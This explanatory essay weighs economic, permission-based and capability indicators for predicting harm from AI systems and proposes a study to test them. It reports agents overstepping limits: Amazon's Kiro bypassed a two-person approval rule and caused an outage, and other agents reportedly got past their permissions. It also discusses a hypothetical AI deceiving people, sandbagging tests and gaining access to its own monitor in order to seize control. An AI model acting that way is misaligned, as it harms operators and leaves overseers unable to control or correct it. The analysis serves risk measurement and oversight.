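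## Which indicator better predicts the harm an AI system can do?

Records of AI failures are too incomplete for anyone to find the best indicator by counting past cases. People can still compare indicators by asking what a good one would do:

- It tracks the harm in question.
- It moves early enough for somebody to act.
- It seldom misses dangerous systems or flags safe ones.
- Different people can measure it and get the same answer.
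- Nobody can easily improve the reading without reducing the danger.

| Indicator | When it moves | What it misses | False alarms | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Usually late | Cheap systems with wide access | Profitable systems that can reach little | Shared rules, but no separate category for AI |
| AI companies' revenue or valuation | Valuations can move early | Free, internal and secret systems | Investment bubbles | Easy for listed companies |
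| Granted permissions | Before the first action | Access through security flaws; influence over people | Broad rights held by simple programs | Lists exist, but have no common unit |
| Effective access | Before the first action, if somebody tests it | Flaws nobody has found | Broad rights held by simple programs | Slow and expensive |
| Capability | Often before release | Weak systems with wide access | Skilled systems connected to nothing | Many tests, which models can outgrow |

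GDP is better measured than any other indicator in the table. Countries compile it under shared rules and publish it regularly, so an economist can compare Japan in 1995 with Brazil in 2025. Companies have little reason to misreport sales to make their AI look safe, and outside auditors check the revenue of listed companies.

Authority, unlike GDP, has no agreed unit for comparing, say, permission to send 10,000 emails with permission to delete one database. Counting credentials can also mislead. A company that replaces a one-year key with one-hour tokens will issue up to 8,760 credentials a year instead of one, but a thief who copies one of the tokens can do less with it. Permission lists are also easy to game, because an agent that works through an employee's login can have no permissions listed under its own name.

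The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what people do with the warning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents will cause a serious incident next year. An inspector flags the 300 with the broadest permissions and catches 9 of the 10. The other 291 are false alarms, but a flagged agent is still about 21 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. This would be a good way to choose which agents to inspect, but it would be a terrible basis for bans because 97% of the banned agents would not have caused a serious incident.

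### Why access and capability multiply

The deliberate harm an AI system could do depends on its access multiplied by its ability to use that access. If either is zero, the harm is zero. Capability can also increase access, since a skilled system may get past its permissions, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face.

Four invented systems show how misleading a single measure can be:

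| System | Value per year | Damage its permissions allow | Expected damage if it tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation service | $5 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Research agent on an isolated computer | $500,000 | $100,000 | $1.1 million |
| Password-reset agent | $50,000 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Old log-sorting agent | $20,000 | $30 million | $30,000 |

The ranking by permissions is the exact reverse of the ranking by value. The last column also accounts for skill. The log sorter runs on a weak model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing the damage its permissions allow, so it falls from first place to last. The password-reset agent has a 50 percent chance. The research agent would certainly do the $100,000 of damage its permissions allow, and it has a 5 percent chance of breaking out and doing another $20 million, a risk that its short list of permissions doesn't show.

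The last column applies only to deliberate harm. Low skill can make accidental harm more likely, because a weak model with administrator rights may delete the wrong folder. The best indicator therefore depends on the kind of harm.

### An accident in one organization

Effective access should best predict how bad an accident in a single organization could get, especially if the measure also covers whether people can undo the agent's actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a case in which Amazon's agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The value of the bug fix would have been a poor predictor of the size of the outage.

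Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of broad and narrow access. In December 2025, a market research firm conducted telephone interviews with 205 infrastructure security leaders in seven industries, at organizations with at least 500 employees. All were in the US, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Among organizations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76 percent reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17 percent of those where access matched the task.

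Teleport, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for controlling access. In *2026 Research*, a post on the company's blog, Pitts (2026) writes that narrow access "can reduce AI-related incident rates by up to 4.5x." The survey found a correlation, which can't establish that narrow access reduces incidents.

The survey also defined incidents loosely. Overall, 35 percent of organizations had confirmed an incident and another 24 percent only suspected one. Teleport doesn't report how severe the incidents were, so a brief configuration error might count the same as a stolen customer database. It also doesn't compare incident rates by the value of the AI systems, so the survey can't show whether access predicts harm better than value does.

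Teleport doesn't publish the sizes of the two groups, but its percentages imply them. For the overall rate to be 59 percent, the broad-access group must have had about 146 organizations and the other about 59. Only about 10 of those 59 reported an incident. Even with groups this small, chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap.

Other differences between the organizations might explain some of the link between AI access and incidents. Those that were confident in their AI had an incident rate of 72 percent, compared with 33 percent for the rest. Rates also ranged from 84 percent in financial services to 36 percent in the industry with the lowest rate. Firms that use more AI have more chances for something to go wrong, and may also grant it more access.

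During the debate over smoking and lung cancer, statisticians showed how strong a hidden factor must be to explain a gap between two groups. To explain all of a 4.5-fold gap, a single factor must raise the incident rate at least 4.5-fold and be at least 4.5 times as common in the group with the higher incident rate. Confidence is associated with a 2.2-fold difference and industry with at most a 2.3-fold difference, so neither could explain the whole gap alone. Several factors together might, and Teleport shows no analysis that adjusts for them.

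Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the same person described both the access and the incidents. A security chief whose AI system has just leaked a password is likely to conclude that it had too much access. Based on the implied group sizes, about nine in ten organizations with an incident called their AI over-privileged, compared with about four in ten without one. Incidents may explain some of that difference by changing people's opinions of the access they had granted.

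*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) also seems to favor authority as the indicator. It collects 487 public records of agent failures and security flaws, and examines closely 336 in which a generative AI system had acted. Real harm occurred in 8 percent of the records for assistants, 8 percent for systems that need approval, 24 percent for partly autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones.

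Kumar and colleagues decline to conclude that autonomy causes harm, because the records reached the public in different ways. When security researchers responsibly disclose a flaw, it usually hasn't hurt anyone. Of 199 such records in the full registry, only 2 involved real harm, compared with 87 of 92 records of agents failing without an attacker. The group that needs approval contained two records of real-world attacks or spontaneous failures, while the fully autonomous group contained 33. The rise from 8 to 54 percent may therefore mostly reflect differences in who reported the incidents and which kinds they reported.

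The survey and the registry are therefore weak evidence that access predicts accidents. A better reason to use access as an indicator is that an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. Value is still useful for estimating how quickly the owner would agree to switch the agent off.

### A simultaneous failure in many organizations

Economic measures are more useful when many organizations could fail together, because sales roughly indicate how many depend on the same supplier. Revenue by model would be a better measure than AI's total share of GDP. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of output in each of two countries. The first divides the work equally among ten unrelated models, and the second uses a single model for all of it. A fault that stops one model would halt a tenth of the AI work in the first country and all of it in the second.

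Even revenue by model can be a very poor guide to the damage. Hulten's theorem, which would justify using revenue, holds only for small disruptions and doesn't cover agents that delete files rather than simply stop working. A phone maker's free assistant, for example, would have no sales of its own but could still expose millions of people's messages in a single day.

The most informative number would be the total effective access of all copies of one model, with extra weight for access to hospitals, power companies and other organizations that people can't easily replace. Nobody has that number today, but a regulator could start by asking each essential organization to report which model its agents use and the most damaging action they could take. The regulator would also need to estimate how likely the copies are to fail together.

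### A deliberate seizure of control

No AI system has seized control of a country or a company, so nobody can calculate how often any indicator would have predicted such a takeover. Comparing the indicators therefore depends on theory and smaller incidents.

Capability matters much more here than it does for accidents. A clumsy agent with administrator rights might wreck a company's files, but to keep control when people are trying to take it away, an agent would need to plan, deceive and recover from setbacks. Developers can test for some of these skills before release, but a system might deliberately do badly on the tests to hide its abilities.

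Capability and access give a better warning together than either does alone. Used separately, they would flag every leading model for its capability and every backup program for its access. The more useful warning is a capable system gaining access to something that would help it keep control, such as the code for training its successor or the monitor that checks its actions. This is close to what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability." It doesn't show that the system will seize control, because none of the five indicators measures whether it has a reason to try.

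Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap:

G = capability of AI systems − people's capacity to control them

They warn that neither quantity has an agreed numerical measure, so the subtraction is shorthand rather than a calculation. It is still a useful reminder that a rise in capability can be harmless if monitoring and limits on access improve enough. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have had plenty of margin.

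GDP share is the weakest indicator of whether an AI system could seize control, because that could happen before AI is in widespread commercial use. Company valuations may move earlier, but they reflect what investors hope to earn rather than what an agent could take over.

### A slow loss of human influence

Economic share is much more important if people lose influence gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and every system does exactly what its owner asks.

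The argument starts from why powerful institutions serve people at all. People control them explicitly through voting and consumer choice, but the institutions also depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. A government that treats its population badly enough risks strikes, lower tax revenue and soldiers who refuse orders. If AI can do most of the work people do now, institutions can keep running without people's cooperation. Citizens might still vote, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring them.

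In the other three outcomes, AI's share of the economy is at best a sign of danger. In this one, it helps cause the harm, because people lose bargaining power as the economy stops needing their work. Total GDP may not show this at all. Suppose an economy grows from $30 trillion to $60 trillion while the share of income paid for work falls from 60 to 20 percent. Output has doubled, but workers' total income has fallen from $18 trillion to $12 trillion.

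Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in every standard model of automation and growth, labor's share of income falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can, and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income. The essay questions whether this result is as certain as the models suggest.

People could also keep their influence by owning the machines, or by having governments tax the machines and share the money. Investors who don't work still have some power today, and AI advisers might help ordinary people manage their savings. But property and benefits depend on the state continuing to protect them. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit objects to answers that keep shifting responsibility elsewhere. States can regulate companies, culture can influence states, and money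 can shape culture, but the state, culture and the economy may all come to depend less on people at the same time.

This reply shows only that the safeguards could fail together. People still hold power at the start and have strong reasons to keep it, so they might notice the change and resist. The historical evidence for a quiet handover is mixed. Britain's monarchs now reign without governing, but their predecessors lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

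Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking both AI's share of GDP and the share of companies' decisions that AI makes. Tracking both is sensible because the economic figure alone could understate AI's influence. For example, AI might produce 5 percent of a bank's value added but make 90 percent of its lending decisions. Both shares are hard to measure, and a count of decisions might give choosing a paper supplier the same weight as closing a factory. Labor's share of income is easier to measure, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

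*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to measure the loss of human influence more directly, by studying conversations with AI assistants. It finds assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depend on the user's values, and users appear to follow these scripts word for word. The potential for disempowerment rose over time in the user feedback data, although the cause is uncertain. The study examines whether individuals lose control of their own beliefs and choices, not whether a government still needs them.

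Any of these measures might change too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of human control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Researchers don't yet know at what points lost influence would become hard to recover. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their study of losing control because it is highly uncertain, so their emphasis on permissions doesn't resolve this problem.

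Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating a great deal to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep the right to decide, can replace the systems and can change the arrangement. A government could check this by occasionally taking a decision back from AI and seeing whether its staff can still make it.

### A study that could decide the matter

Existing incident records can't show whether value or access predicts harm better. Kumar and colleagues collected harmful events but don't know how many agents ran without trouble. Their records also contain too little information on permissions and financial losses to analyze either. Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents and found that reports rarely document approval requirements, how long an agent kept running or how widely it could act.

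A better study would choose ordinary deployments at random, before anyone knew which would fail, and record for each:

- the yearly value it adds, and separately what a week without it would cost;
- its permissions, scored by the worst action they allow;
- its effective access, found by testers who try to get past those permissions;
- its capability on tasks that resemble misuse of its access;
- how many actions it takes, and how closely people monitor it.

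Researchers would then follow the deployments for a year. People who hadn't seen the earlier measurements would estimate the damage from each incident, so that hindsight couldn't affect the scores. Among deployments with an incident, the researchers could fit:

log(damage) = a + b × log(value) + c × log(access) + d × log(capability)

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so this equation suits the idea that access and capability multiply. If b were close to zero and c clearly positive, value would add little to a prediction that already used access and capability. If b were large and c close to zero, low economic value would be a strong reason to expect little harm. A separate equation would predict whether any incident happens, since most deployments would have none. The researchers should fit both equations on half of the deployments and test their predictions on the other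 half.

The study would have to be large. If 2 percent of deployments had a serious incident each year, following 5,000 deployments for a year would produce only about 100 incidents. A cyber insurer might be well placed to run the study because it already collects information about its customers' systems and pays for their losses. However, customers might hide weaknesses from a company that sets their premiums.

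Even in this study, an apparent effect of access could be due to something else, such as a careless engineering team. Companies could isolate the effect of access by randomly giving half of their new agents narrow permissions and leaving the rest on their usual settings. If narrow permissions cut the yearly incident rate from 4 to 2 percent, a trial with about 1,100 agents in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

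A one-year study would be much less informative about rare disasters, since a single billion-dollar loss could outweigh all the other incidents combined. Researchers also couldn't observe a seizure of control that hasn't happened or a loss of influence that takes decades. But they could learn something about deliberate misuse by leaving decoy passwords where the agents can find them and recording which agents try to log in with them.
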